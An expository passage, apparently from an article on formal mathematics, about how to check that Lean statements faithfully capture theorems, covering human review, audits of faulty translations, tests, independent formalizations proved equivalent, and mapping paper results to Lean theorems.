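Someone has to read the formal statement and every new definition it depends on, and the amount of work this takes varies enormously. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's formal theorem about the zeros of the zeta function takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. Stating the Hodge conjecture requires more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The length of the proof doesn't affect this work, so a reader can check the statement of a 17-million-line proof in minutes if the definitions are already in the library.

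The published part of LEAN-GAP went through a two-person review. A contributor first rewrote each exercise as a self-contained theorem, including every condition the textbook had mentioned earlier, and prepared a Lean version. A second mathematician then compared the two versions. Lee and colleagues had finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises and found the comparison the most laborious part of the project. They used AI assistants as second readers, but people made the decisions.

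Human review isn't enough on its own, since later audits of the dataset of theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* found mistakes in 11 of 50 translations that reviewers had approved. Tests can catch some of the mistakes that reviewers miss. With the faulty definition of twin primes, for example, Lean can't prove `TwinPrime 5`, because 6 is not prime. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* now asks anyone who changes a statement to include a test showing that the new version is neither trivially provable nor trivially refutable. It also keeps proofs that exploit the known faults, and each proof should stop compiling when someone repairs the fault it exploits.

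For a stronger test, separate teams can formalize the same statement and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If each team has a 22% chance of making a mistake, as in the *Annals* dataset, and the teams work independently, both will be wrong about 5% of the time. Even then, the equivalence proof will usually fail unless they made the same mistake. Two AI systems that learned from the same texts may misread the statement in the same way, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

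The Millennium collection already applies this test to the Riemann hypothesis, where its statement is provably equivalent to Mathlib's. Two results from autumn 2026 are obvious candidates for the same test. Anthropic and OpenAI each produced a formal proof of VP ≠ VNP, so someone could compare their statements. The collection also has its own statements of Navier–Stokes alternatives (C) and (D), and deriving them from OpenAI's theorems would test whether OpenAI's definitions are faithful.

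Checking the written proof is a separate task. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean code back into English doesn't remove the problem, because someone must still compare the new text with the old one. Authors could instead list the Lean theorem that proves each numbered result in a paper, along with any difference between the two. The change to (10.19) would have appeared in such a list.

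Formally verifying a theorem does not necessarily verify an earlier written proof of it, and this applies to older human work too. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, and after corrections it grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal verification followed in November 2026. The theorem takes one line, so its formal statement is easy to check. How far the verification also confirms Helfgott's written proof depends on how closely the Lean proof follows it.
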